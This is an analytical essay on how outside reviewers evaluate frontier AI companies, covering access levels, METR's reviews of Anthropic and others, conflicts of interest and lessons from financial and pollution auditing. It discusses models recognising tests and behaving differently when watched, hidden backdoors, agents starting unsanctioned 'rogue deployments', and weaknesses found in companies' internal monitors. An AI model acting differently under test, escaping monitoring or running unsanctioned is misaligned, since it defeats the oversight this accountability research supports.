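A fault that occurs in one in 1,000 conversations can still matter, because it would occur about 1,000 times a day in a product that handles a million conversations daily. Reviewers need roughly 3,000 runs for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it, which is cheap if each run is a short question but very expensive if each is a day of work by an AI agent. The runs must also be independent. If a reviewer asks the same question in 5,000 slightly different ways, and the fault arises only with another question, none of the 5,000 runs will reveal it.

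More test runs don't help if the fault never appears under test conditions. This could happen because the model recognises the test, or because the fault appears only after an agent has worked for many hours with access to a company's real systems. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists similar possibilities among its limitations. Anthropic's models may recognise evaluations more often than the company believes, and some context-dependent misalignment may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects.

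Suppose there are 100 models, of which 10 have a fault that appears in 1 of 1,000 test runs, another 10 have a fault that never appears in tests, and 80 have no fault. Reviewers run 5,000 tests on each. They will probably catch all 10 models with the detectable fault, and the other 90 will pass. Of those 90, 10 have the hidden fault, or about 11 per cent. If the reviewers ran five million tests on each model, the figure would still be 11 per cent.

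A model may behave differently when it recognises a test, so reviewers need evidence beyond test results. Logs of ordinary use can show what the model does when nobody is testing it. Training records might show that the developer accidentally rewarded this behavior. Internal access might let reviewers detect that the model has recognised a test, or suppress that recognition and see what changes. Each of these has some chance of revealing the problem, though none is certain to.

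### Three levels of access

Evaluators and companies often describe access so loosely that outsiders can't compare one review with another. Charnock and colleagues separate it into access to the model, information about the model, and the time available. They call access to inputs and outputs black-box, limited access to the model's internal workings grey-box, and full access to those workings white-box. They combine the three aspects into levels of access.

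| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box: queries before release, including checkpoints, versions without safeguards and the raw chain of thought | Topics in the training data, the developer's standing instructions to the model, statements about internal test results, and a description of the safeguards | At least 20 business days | A minor update, or a new model with low risk |
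| AL2 | Grey-box: also fine-tuning, the probabilities of the model's outputs, and the responses of safety classifiers | Also the settings for tools and data access, and a detailed account of how the company ran its own tests | At least 20 business days | A large jump in capabilities |
| AL3 | White-box: also full access to activations, classifiers and the signals used in training | Also a breakdown of the training data, full internal test reports and transcripts, and rules on employees' access | More than 20 business days | A release decision that depends on the result |

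A reviewer who can query a model for five days, with its safeguards on and its reasoning hidden, doesn't reach even AL1, the lowest level of access. Charnock and colleagues think frontier companies could clearly provide AL2, since developers have already given several parts of it to at least some outsiders. For example, OpenAI and Anthropic gave the British and American government testers several versions of their safety classifiers, along with details of known weaknesses. As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator that had tried white-box methods on a closed model, one whose weights the developer keeps private. The evidence that these methods find more comes from models that anyone can download.

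A company doesn't have to provide every aspect of access at the same level, because strength in one can sometimes make up for weakness in another. For example, reviewers who can read a model's probabilities need fewer runs, which helps when time is short. But this doesn't always work. Reviewers with a complete list of the training data might still be unable to find a backdoor without internal access, and a week is too short to make much use of that access.

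The levels are designed for tests of dangerous capabilities, so they leave out some things that a review of a whole company would need, such as staff interviews. A reviewer could have AL3 access to a model and never learn that the team monitoring it had lost half its staff.

### What the EU means by "appropriate" access

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is voluntary, and developers can sign it to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories agree to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, information and time. The appropriate standard may be "best practice", "the state of the art", or "other more innovative processes", but the Code doesn't specify what reviewers should get under each. Charnock and colleagues suggest that the three phrases correspond to AL1, AL2 and AL3.

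Their reading is plausible, but a company could dispute parts of it. They justify AL1 as the minimum with a rule on monitoring models after release, under which evaluators should get access to the chain of thought and to the model versions with the fewest safeguards. Giving the same access before release would probably cost about as much and be about as risky, so they infer that evaluators should have it then too. A company's lawyer might answer that the drafters wrote the rule for monitoring after release and could have extended it to the earlier stage if they had wanted to.

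The Code defines "best practice" as practice that model providers accept as the best way to assess and reduce serious risks. If all the large developers gave outsiders only a week of access through a chat window, they could therefore claim that this was accepted practice. It would make more sense to base access on what reviewers need to answer the question. AEF-1, a separate standard for outside evaluations, does this by requiring enough technical access to assess the specific characteristics under review. "Enough" is still vague, but an evaluator can dispute it with evidence, such as a list of the claims it couldn't check.

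The Code is clearer about time. It treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most serious risks and evaluation methods. The week that outsiders had with Claude Sonnet 4.5 is far short of this. But "most" allows exceptions, and a developer might argue that a model was only a small update to one that evaluators already knew. A fixed period can also be a problem if the developer keeps changing the model, since evaluators may spend a month testing a version that differs from the one the public gets.

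Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that the Code is open to interpretation and that they relied on public information about what companies provide, so some reviewers may be getting more than is publicly known. Until European officials or courts settle the meaning of "appropriate", developers will have a lot of freedom to decide it.

### How access has grown since 2025

METR tested OpenAI's o3 model before its release in April 2025. METR said it did the testing in a relatively short time and with only simple software around the model. It expected that more effort would have improved o3's performance, so the results probably understated what the model could do.

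For the October 2025 pilot review, Anthropic gave METR much more information. Anthropic had written a report arguing that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed very little risk of sabotaging people's work in ways that could lead to catastrophe. METR received the unredacted report, a draft critique of it by an internal Anthropic team, samples of data from earlier safety tests, and the evidence behind a decision that Opus 4 had not crossed one of the company's danger thresholds. It also interviewed key employees. Using an "assurance checklist" similar to one from its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5, METR asked Anthropic to confirm the assumptions that METR expected its conclusions to depend on.

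METR agreed that the risk was very low. An earlier version of its review listed six significant and 17 minor problems with Anthropic's argument, and the final version listed three and nine. Anthropic had addressed many of the problems by revising its report, which is some evidence that the review had an effect. But revising an argument is easier than improving a model, and METR relied mostly on evidence that Anthropic had produced. For example, it could ask how Anthropic had checked the accuracy of its monitoring, but that is different from checking the monitoring itself.

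METR did a similar review of Anthropic's report on a later model, Claude Opus 4.6, in early 2026. METR again received the unredacted report and the internal critique, and Anthropic answered more than two dozen of its questions (METR, 2026).

The four companies in METR's February and March 2026 risk-reporting exercise (Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) let METR test their internal models and read the models' raw chains of thought. METR wanted to know whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", in which agents run without anyone's knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly could on a small scale, but couldn't make one robust enough to survive serious efforts to stop it.

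METR could not have reached this conclusion by testing models alone, because it depended partly on how well the companies monitored their agents. But the companies had no agreed standard for what to disclose, and METR wrote that future assessments should have a clearer one. Without such a standard, a reader can't easily tell whether all four companies were equally open.

In September 2026, Dario Amodei promised that Anthropic would give a team of outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access to its training processes as well as its finished models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had started work. Anthropic said it couldn't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help criminals or competitors, but evaluators could study this information and share their evidence and conclusions with the public.

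EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six employees have company equipment, workspace in Anthropic's offices, and a level of access to internal tools similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Dmytro Syzov (2026), writing for the Ukrainian news site Internetua, adds that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the team as they would with colleagues working on alignment. This could make a big difference, because reviewers who can browse internal documents may find a problem that nobody thought to mention, whereas in the earlier reviews METR had to know enough to ask about it.

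Six people can still read only a small part of what a large company produces. Before the arrangement began, the blogger SE Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR had too few staff for the job and that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR had. The possibility of revocation is a good reason to be careful with Anthropic's comparison of the METR team to resident bank examiners, who work inside large banks and have a legal right to see their records, while METR has an agreement with Anthropic. The complaint about staffing is less convincing, because six experts who choose what to look at could easily find more than sixty who have to wait for the company to send them files.

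Reviewers also need expertise and good methods. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face said that inconsistent methods make results hard to compare, and that other people may need a model's weights to reproduce a test. Employee-like access doesn't solve the reproduction problem, because nobody without that access can repeat what the METR team did.

### A review that found low risk and weak evidence

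Five days after Anthropic's announcement, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which covers the company's August report. The reviewers explain that they worked under an older agreement, and they describe their review as relatively lightweight. They relied solely on the internal version of the report and did not have the employee-like access that Anthropic had just announced.

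The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment low. They thought so mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do such harm, and gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

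METR's reason for agreeing with Anthropic matters a great deal, though people might remember only that it agreed. If a model is safe because it isn't very capable, the conclusion may no longer hold once the company trains a better one. With good detection methods, the company would find out when that happened. If the methods can't detect a higher risk, a riskier model could get much the same clean result, just as models with a hidden fault passed the tests in the earlier example.

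The review also shows the value of reading internal documents. Jurkovic and colleagues read an unredacted report, and examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. To find out how much weaker, they would probably have needed to examine the monitoring system itself.

For its later *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR had high access to study how much AI speeds up the company's research, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

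### Security, privacy and trade secrets

Companies have good reasons to limit what reviewers see. Someone who stole a frontier model's weights could run the model without the developer's safeguards. Reviewers without access to the weights might still work out details of a model's size and design from the probabilities it assigns to words. A list of prompts that defeat a safety classifier would help the people the classifier is meant to stop. A malicious evaluator could use a helpful-only model to plan a cyberattack.

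A small nonprofit evaluator that holds secrets from several AI companies may be an easier target for attackers than any of the companies. METR (2026) reported that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in March 2026 and ran up a large bill. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection METR had accidentally left exposed. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security.

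Trade secrets are a particular problem when the same evaluator works for competitors. Someone who learns an efficient training method at one company can't forget it before starting at the next, and might give it away by asking an unusually well-informed question. Privacy is also a concern. Logs of real conversations are among the best evidence of how a model behaves outside tests, but they may contain users' medical problems or a client's business plans.

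Companies also have to spend staff time on reviews. Engineers must set up accounts, explain internal systems and check that reviewers handle material safely, often in the busy weeks before a launch. A long review can delay the launch. Charnock and colleagues suggest that companies appoint one person to coordinate the work and adopt common procedures, so they don't have to negotiate every review from scratch.

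Security concerns usually justify controlling how reviewers see sensitive material, and only occasionally justify withholding it. Reviewers can fine-tune a model or examine its activations through an interface while the weights stay on the developer's servers. The developer can give reviewers temporary accounts, limit each person's access to what the work requires, and record every file they open. Confidentiality agreements add a legal penalty for leaks, though a broad agreement could also stop reviewers from reporting a serious problem.

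For the most sensitive material, reviewers can work on site. They might read documents in a secure room, on computers with no outside connection, and leave their own devices at the door. Charnock and colleagues note that other industries routinely use document rooms, escorts and personnel screening. The METR team's use of Anthropic's equipment and offices is similar, since sensitive files don't have to pass through METR's own systems. The main drawback is inconvenience, since reviewers may not be able to use their usual software or consult colleagues elsewhere, and a company that runs the room decides when they can use it.

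Some technical alternatives would let reviewers analyse data without seeing it. A secure enclave, for example, is a protected part of a computer that can run an evaluator's test on a company's data without either side seeing the other's material. Charnock and colleagues think these tools must become more efficient and easier to use before companies can rely on them for large models. For now, it is more practical to have reviewers examine the data in a locked room.

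Evaluators who work on-site still remember what they saw, so they need internal barriers as well. METR (2026) sorts its information into six levels of confidentiality. It restricts details of unreleased models to the researchers directly involved, who refer to the models by codename. It could also assign different people to competing companies, but few people have the necessary skills, and an evaluator that never compares companies might miss that one of them is much less careful than the rest.

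Privacy problems also have partial solutions. A company can remove names from a random sample of conversations, or run the reviewers' search itself and report how many matches it found. Reviewers have to trust that count, though they could check it by planting some conversations of their own and seeing whether the company finds them.

A company can also use security as an excuse to hide something embarrassing. Security is a believable reason for not letting a reviewer take a file home. But if the company won't let a screened reviewer read the same file in a secure room, it should have to explain why that would be dangerous. A good explanation might be that the file gives detailed instructions for making a pathogen and the reviewer is there to check something else.

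### When close access weakens independence

Reviewers who work inside a company may learn more, but they may also become more reluctant to criticise it. They eat with its employees and depend on their goodwill for useful tips. An engineer who mentions a broken monitor over lunch might say nothing next time if the remark appears in a harsh report. Some reviewers may also hope to work for the company one day.

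METR's account of the four-company exercise shows how this can happen without dishonesty. METR left out some unflattering claims because they were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the main conclusion. It also tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the companies. These are reasonable editorial choices, and METR stands by its conclusions. But a reviewer with no relationship to protect might have published a few of those claims with a caveat, and customers might have found the comparisons very useful.

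Even before the embedded arrangement started, METR acknowledged that some of its staff had strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Working in the same office every day could strengthen these ties. Bank regulators face the same risk with resident examiners, which is partly why American regulators rotate senior examiners between banks every few years. AI evaluators could also rotate between companies, although each newcomer would need months to learn a company's systems.

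Keeping reviewers outside the company would avoid the problem, but they would miss much of the evidence. It would be better for reviewers inside the company to gather the evidence and for colleagues who have never worked there to decide what it shows and how bluntly to say so. Those colleagues would also need access to the confidential evidence, so the company would have to trust more people with its secrets.

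## Who chooses and pays the reviewer

Reviewers who see everything they need may still withhold criticism because the company chose them, pays them or might hire them again. Outsiders usually can't tell whether this has happened, so when a review finds nothing wrong, they have to decide how much to trust it based on what they know about the reviewer.

Suppose that 20 of every 100 AI developers have a serious safety problem, and that reviewers never raise false alarms. A reviewer who would disclose 80 per cent of serious problems reports 16 of the 20 and gives clean reports to the other 84 developers, 4 of which have a serious problem. A clean report therefore lowers the chance of a serious problem from 20 per cent to about 5 per cent. A reviewer who would disclose only 20 per cent of serious problems gives 96 clean reports, 16 of them to developers with a serious problem, so a clean report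 lowers the chance only to about 17 per cent.

These two reviewers may be equally skilled. Both might find 80 per cent of problems, with the less forthcoming one keeping quiet about three quarters of those it finds, and their clean reports could look the same. A reader who thinks a clean report is equally likely to come from either reviewer should put the chance of a problem at about 11 per cent. An honest reviewer is therefore much less useful when outsiders have good reason to doubt it.

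A reviewer's ties to the company mainly cast doubt on favorable findings. Since neither reviewer raises false alarms, a warning from either one proves that there is a problem, even if that reviewer is close to the company.

### How accountants define independence

Financial auditors have dealt with this problem for much longer than AI evaluators. The International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants' *International Code of Ethics for Professional Accountants*, which many countries use or adapt, requires auditors to have two kinds of independence. They have independence of mind, which Americans usually call independence in fact, if nothing compromises their professional judgement. They have independence in appearance if a reasonable and informed outsider would be unlikely to think that something had compromised it.

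An auditor married to the client's finance director might be honest, but shareholders have no way of knowing this, and an auditor with no visible ties might still be taking bribes. The code lists five kinds of threat to independence, and the table illustrates them with invented examples from AI.

| Threat | How it can bias an auditor | Invented example in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Self-interest | The auditor gains or loses depending on the result | An evaluator owns shares in the developer |
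| Self-review | The auditor has to judge its own earlier work | An evaluator tests safeguards that it helped design |
| Advocacy | The auditor has promoted the client's position | A consultancy urges its customers to buy the developer's models |
| Familiarity | A long or close relationship makes the auditor too sympathetic or trusting | An evaluator shares a house with a member of the developer's safety team |
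| Intimidation | Pressure deters the auditor from being objective | A developer hints that a harsh report will end the evaluator's access |

If a threat is serious, auditors must remove its cause, apply a safeguard that reduces it to an acceptable level, or turn down the work, even if they disclose the threat.

The code also limits how much an audit firm can depend on one client. If a listed company provides more than 15 per cent of the firm's total fees for two years in a row, the firm normally needs an outside accountant to review its work before it gives its opinion. After five such years it normally has to give up the client. AI evaluators would find this limit hard to meet because there are few frontier developers. An evaluator funded entirely by developers' fees would need at least seven developers as clients, paying roughly equal amounts, to keep each below 15 per cent.

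### American rules after Enron

The energy company Enron collapsed in 2001 after hiding large debts. In 2000, its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned about $25 million from auditing Enron and about $27 million from other work. An audit partner who upset Enron's managers would have put both fees at risk. Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which changed the rules for auditors of American public companies.

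The Act bans auditors from selling certain other services to the companies they audit, such as keeping their books, designing their financial information systems, running their internal audits or acting as their managers. This prevents auditors from reviewing their own work, since an auditor who designed the accounting system would be reluctant to call it defective. It also stops managers from rewarding a lenient auditor with lucrative consulting work.

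Managers no longer choose the auditor either. A committee of directors who take no fees from the company beyond their board pay must appoint, pay and oversee the auditor, and settle any disagreement between the auditor and management over financial reporting. A finance director therefore can't sack the auditor for questioning the accounts. The committee still pays the auditor with the company's money, but it has a good reason to want an honest audit, because false accounts mostly hurt the shareholders it works for. The board committees in the White House Accord have a weaker incentive, because much of the harm from a dangerous model would fall on outsiders.

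The partner who leads the audit and the partner who reviews it must step down after five years, to limit their familiarity with the client. The audit firm itself can stay indefinitely, so the new partners still risk losing the client. If someone who worked on a company's audit becomes its chief executive or one of its top finance officers, the audit firm must wait out a cooling-off period of at least a year before it can audit that company's accounts.

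The Act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects audit firms with more than 100 public-company clients every year and smaller ones at least every three years. Inspectors examine the files of selected audits, and the board can fine a firm or bar it from auditing public companies. AI evaluators have no equivalent, so readers usually have to rely on an evaluator's own account of how carefully it did its work.

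Independence rules make an auditor more willing to report a problem but don't help it find one, so auditors can still miss enormous frauds. In 2020 the German payments company Wirecard said that €1.9 billion on its books probably did not exist, though EY had approved its accounts for years.

### The EU's conditions for auditing online platforms

Article 37 of the European Union's Digital Services Act applies similar rules to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. At least once a year, each must pay for an independent audit of whether it meets its duties under the Act, such as assessing the risks its service poses to children.

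The auditor must have no conflict of interest with the company. It must not have sold the company non-audit services related to the subject of the audit in the previous 12 months, and must promise not to do so for 12 months afterwards. It can't audit the same company for more than ten years in a row, and its fee can't depend on the result. It must also have proven expertise, objectivity and professional ethics.

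These conditions still let the company choose its own auditor. An auditor that charges €2 million a year can't earn a bonus for a clean report, but after the first audit it could earn another €18 million over the next nine years if the company keeps rehiring it. The ban on other services covers only those related to the audit, so the auditor might have large contracts with another part of the company. The general ban on conflicts of interest could still prohibit this, but a general ban is much easier to dispute than a fixed rule. Illinois's law on frontier models also lets the developer hire its own auditor.

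### An experiment with pollution auditors

The best evidence on whether it matters who chooses and pays an auditor comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year experiment there with the state's pollution regulator, reported in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). They knew of no reform anywhere that had fundamentally changed private auditors' incentives. After Enron, three former heads of the US securities regulator supported requiring companies to change auditors regularly, but Congress did not adopt the idea.

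From 1996, highly polluting factories in Gujarat had to hire an auditor, who visited three times a year, measured their pollution and reported to the regulator. Regulators, auditors and factories all told the researchers that this system produced unreliable information, despite safeguards that looked strict. Audit teams had to renew their certificates every two years, no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off firms that filed inaccurate reports. Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but taking all the measurements at a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000, so some auditors were probably not taking them all.

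The researchers randomly chose 233 of 473 factories to use a new system, while the other 240 kept the old one. The new system made four changes:

1. The researchers randomly assigned each factory an auditor, and the factory had to use it.
2. A central pool paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per audit in the first year, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
3. Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20 per cent of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers called these visits backchecks.
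4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the backchecks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The researchers also arranged surprise measurements at some of the factories under the old system. These showed that 29 per cent of the audits had falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they were unlikely to attract attention. The gap between reported and actual pollution was especially large for particulate matter, a harmful air pollutant. According to a research summary by Duflo and colleagues, auditors reported 7 per cent of factories over the limit when the true figure was 59 per cent.

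Under the new system, auditors were 80 per cent less likely to falsely report that a factory complied. The factories' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings typically vary), and the dirtiest factories made most of the cuts. The regulator kept its harshest penalties for factories far above the limit, so those factories faced the greatest risk from an honest report.

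Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, including 15 of the 34 firms active in the second year. Duflo and colleagues found that these firms reported more truthfully under the new system than under the old one, so the improvement didn't come only from replacing dishonest firms with honest ones.

The experiment can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because every factory in the new system got all of them. Duflo and colleagues have some non-experimental evidence that paying auditors for accuracy helped. They also argue that the changes support each other. Without backchecks, a factory could secretly pay its assigned auditor for a good report. If factories could still choose their auditors, firms known for leniency would win more business even with occasional backchecks. And an assigned auditor won't do the work properly if the fee doesn't cover the cost. So the results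 don't establish that central payment would work on its own.

### How far the results apply to AI

Duflo and colleagues caution that their findings may not carry over to other industries. Pollution is unusually easy to check because a second team can measure the same chimney with the same equipment. A second team of AI evaluators could repeat a hacking test and compare the scores, but no instrument measures whether "the risk of catastrophe is low". Two honest teams could disagree about that, and paying them for accuracy might just reward them for agreeing with each other.

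Gujarat also had dozens of audit firms, and they offered to do more audits under the new system than were needed. By contrast, very few organisations can properly evaluate a frontier model, and some of them have conflicts of interest. If only three are qualified and two have ties to the developer, only one is left, so the reviewer can't be chosen at random.

The regulator in Gujarat could close a factory or cut off its electricity. This power is probably why honest reports led to cleaner factories, so honest reports about AI may change less where no regulator can act on them.

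There is also no sign that AI evaluators invent results, as some of the pollution auditors apparently did. A biased evaluator would more likely leave out an awkward finding or describe it too gently, and repeating its tests wouldn't reveal that. But the experiment is a strong reason to doubt that certificates and rotation are enough when companies choose and pay their reviewers, because Gujarat had both and many of its auditors still filed false reports.

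### METR's funding and social ties

METR avoids the most obvious conflict of interest by taking no money from AI companies. It says it is funded by donations, though AI companies have given it access to their models and free tokens (the units of text they charge for). METR's *Updates* reports that it raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months before August 2026, so it doesn't need developers' fees. Auditors' rules are a demanding standard for METR, which has said it is not an auditor, but they are worth applying now that Anthropic relies on METR staff as embedded evaluators.

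Gyges argues that METR is not meaningfully independent of Anthropic, partly because it gets free tokens, the main product AI companies sell, and these could be worth millions of dollars. Evaluators need to use a model to test it, and a company could make testing unaffordable by charging them. But METR also uses free tokens for general research and engineering. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR took no payment for its October 2026 assessment of Anthropic and used the company's free tokens mostly for data analysis. METR could answer most of this objection by publishing the value of what each company gives it and paying for any tokens it doesn't need for tests.

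Gyges also complains that METR has had funding from a donor with ties to Anthropic. Coefficient Giving, formerly called Open Philanthropy, is a major funder of nonprofit work on AI, and Gyges writes that its main donors are investors in Anthropic. Its former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president, Daniela Amodei. Coefficient Giving funded the research centre that METR split off from. Gyges accepts that METR seems to have mostly cut this tie, but points out that METR's recent funding includes $10 million from a RAND Corporation programme that Coefficient Giving paid for. Gyges suspects that the money was always likely to end up at METR, but admits to having no proof.

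None of this shows that a donor has influenced a METR report. Donors who own part of Anthropic would gain from a favourable report, but they may also be funding METR because they want someone to find dangers. Even so, a reasonable outsider would want to know how much of an evaluator's money comes from the developer's investors. METR could answer by listing its large donors and any stakes they hold in AI companies. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) criticises the AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard for letting donors keep such stakes undisclosed.

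METR's social ties to AI companies are harder to fix. It has disclosed that it works from Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts some of those companies' employees. Gyges argues that accountants would normally have a conflict of interest if they had lived with or dated the people they were auditing, or if their bosses had that kind of history with the client's managers.

Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that one of the lead outside investigators of the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's systems is married to Paul Christiano, who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. A METR spokesperson said that Christiano joined after the investigation ended. If so, the investigator was not reporting on a spouse's organisation at the time, but the later appointment still makes the investigation look less independent.

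Job offers are a more direct problem. Bak-Coleman reports, citing METR's disclosures, that one of the evaluators in its October assessment of Anthropic was in talks with the company about a job. METR still answered "No" to AEF-1's question about employment, which covers only staff who work for the developer while evaluating it. METR disclosed the talks, but readers can do little with that information except trust the report less. METR would have done better to take the evaluator off the assessment. The accountants' code requires members of an audit team to tell their firm when they start negotiating a job with a client, so that the firm can do this.

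AEF-1's question also doesn't cover jobs that reviewers recently left. A former OpenAI employee who had moved to METR worked on METR's early 2026 risk report, which covered OpenAI. Bak-Coleman notes that this did not appear in the report's AEF-1 checklist. By contrast, the scientific journal *PNAS* asks authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months.

Other evaluators have similar ties. One researcher consulted for OpenAI on AI persuasion and contributed to its published safety report on GPT-4o, then later co-wrote a Transluce study that evaluated the same model. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025, and Goodfire is now one of OpenAI's embedded assessors. If Anthropic still owns the stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would not forbid the work. A competitor's stake could make an assessor too harsh rather than too lenient, although Goodfire's announcements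 don't suggest that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

AI companies and safety officials reply that the research community has always been small and close-knit, and that people from frontier companies are well suited to evaluating models. That is a good reason for evaluators to hire them, but a much weaker one for letting them review a former employer straight away or keeping them on a review while they negotiate a job with the company being reviewed.

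The strongest evidence in METR's favour is that it has published findings unfavourable to its hosts. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion about the risks of automating AI research. METR staff also spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring systems and found several new weaknesses. A later exercise at OpenAI, with an employee of the research group Redwood Research, found more. METR therefore does report some problems, but we can't tell from these cases whether it would disclose most of them or only a few, because nobody outside knows what it left out.

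Some critics suspect METR of the opposite bias, of being too quick to see danger. They point to its staff's ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible and includes many people who fear an AI catastrophe. Critics who agree that METR isn't independent may therefore disagree about whether it is likely to overstate or understate the danger.

Gyges suggests that METR hire an accounting firm to publicly review its conflicts of interest. METR already has a policy of reducing conflicts where it can and disclosing the rest, so the accountants could check whether METR follows the policy and whether the policy is strict enough. The review would cost little compared with METR's budget. METR would still need the companies' permission to do its most valuable work, though. A reputation for leniency could win even an unpaid evaluator more access, just as it could win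 an auditor in Gujarat more fees.

### Accenture's business with Anthropic

Anthropic does pay its other embedded evaluator, the consulting company Accenture. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced in September that Faculty, an AI business owned by Accenture, would lead tests of Anthropic's models and safeguards, including tests of alignment. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. According to Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026), Anthropic also said in the announcement that money for evaluators should come from pooled or government sources, but that neither exists yet. Anthropic was honest to admit the conflict of interest, but the admission doesn't make an evaluator any freer to criticise the company that pays it.

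Even if all of Anthropic's $1 billion went to Accenture, it would come to $200 million a year, or about 0.3 per cent of Accenture's annual revenue of roughly $70 billion. That is far below the accountants' 15 per cent limit. A bigger problem may be that the people who run Faculty, who will lead the work, could depend on the contract much more heavily than Accenture does.

Accenture also has a large business built on Anthropic's products. Stanciuc reports that Accenture is the biggest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. In December 2025 the two companies announced a joint business group to help large organisations adopt Claude. They said about 30,000 Accenture employees would be trained on it. If Accenture's evaluators found a serious flaw in Claude, its consultants might have to explain to customers why they had recommended it.

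American audit rules let an auditor buy a client's products as an ordinary consumer, so under these rules Accenture could probably use Claude Code if it got no special terms. But the rules ban nearly all other direct business relationships between an auditor and its client. A joint group that helps sell the client's product would almost certainly break that ban, so Accenture would have to give up either the group or the evaluation.

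Anthropic's own test of independence is that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture as a whole clearly doesn't depend on Anthropic's fees. It's less clear whether it depends on Anthropic operationally, since a great many of its programmers use Claude Code and switching would be costly.

Accenture's reliance on Claude also gives it a reason to look hard for problems. If a model leaks a bank's data, the bank will blame the consultants who installed it. But Accenture could protect itself by privately asking Anthropic to fix a flaw, so it has a stronger interest in finding problems than in publishing them.

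METR and Accenture have different conflicts of interest, so Anthropic benefits from using both. Suppose each would disclose half of all serious problems. A clean report from one of them lowers a 20 per cent chance of a serious problem to about 11 per cent. If their failures to disclose are unrelated, clean reports from both lower it to about 6 per cent. But Anthropic invited both and can end both arrangements, so each might keep quiet about the same embarrassing problem. In that case, the second report would add little.

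### Other ways to choose and pay reviewers

A levy is a charge that the law imposes on every company in an industry, so a company can't stop paying because it dislikes a reviewer's report. The American board that inspects auditors gets most of its money this way, mainly from public companies in proportion to their market value. The EU charges large online platforms a yearly fee for supervising them under the Digital Services Act. A levy of 0.1 per cent of revenue would raise $20 million a year from an AI developer with annual revenue of $20 billion.

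The EU caps each platform's fee at 0.05 per cent of its worldwide net income, so a company that makes no profit pays nothing. AI developers can spend so heavily on computing that they lose money while releasing very powerful models. A levy on revenue, or on the computing power used for training, would avoid this problem, but it would need a new law, and someone would still have to decide which evaluators get the money.

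Companies could set up a pooled fund without waiting for a law. If six developers each contributed $20 million a year and an independent board distributed the $120 million among evaluators, a developer that left in anger would remove only a sixth of the money, whereas an evaluator paid by that developer alone would lose all its funding. But all six might prefer lenient evaluators, and they could pressure the board together. The fund would be safer if they paid several years' money into an irrevocable trust, as Meta did for its Oversight Board. A single company could do the same for its own evaluator.

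Neither method helps much if the developer still picks the reviewer, because a reputation for leniency would still attract clients. A regulator or independent board could assign reviewers instead. The developer could object to a candidate for a stated reason, such as a competitor owning a stake in the reviewer, but could not keep rejecting candidates until it got the one it wanted. In 2010, the US Senate voted for a similar system to assign credit-rating agencies to complex financial products. Congress replaced it with a requirement to study the idea, and regulators never adopted the system.

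The assigning body could also arrange backchecks, in which a second team repeats a random sample of the tests. If that team repeated a fifth of them, an evaluator who skewed ten results would have only about an 11 per cent chance that none of the ten was rechecked. The second team would need the same access as the first, which many companies would resist. Backchecks also wouldn't catch an evaluator who measured everything correctly but wrote too favourable a conclusion.

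Governments can also do the evaluations themselves. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compared how nine industries, including aviation and nuclear cybersecurity, organise their audits. Public bodies tend to be more involved where the risks to others are severe and uncertain, checks are costly and intrusive, and the information is sensitive. They also tend to be more involved where a few companies dominate the market, because a slow-growing public body can keep up when there are fewer companies to audit. Many of these conditions apply to frontier AI.

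Stein and colleagues say that auditors chosen by the companies they audit have a reason to be lenient, to be chosen again, while auditors appointed by a public body have more reason to do good work. Public appointment isn't enough by itself, because many publicly appointed auditors also sell consulting. Private auditors can hire and expand more quickly because they don't have to go through a public tender.

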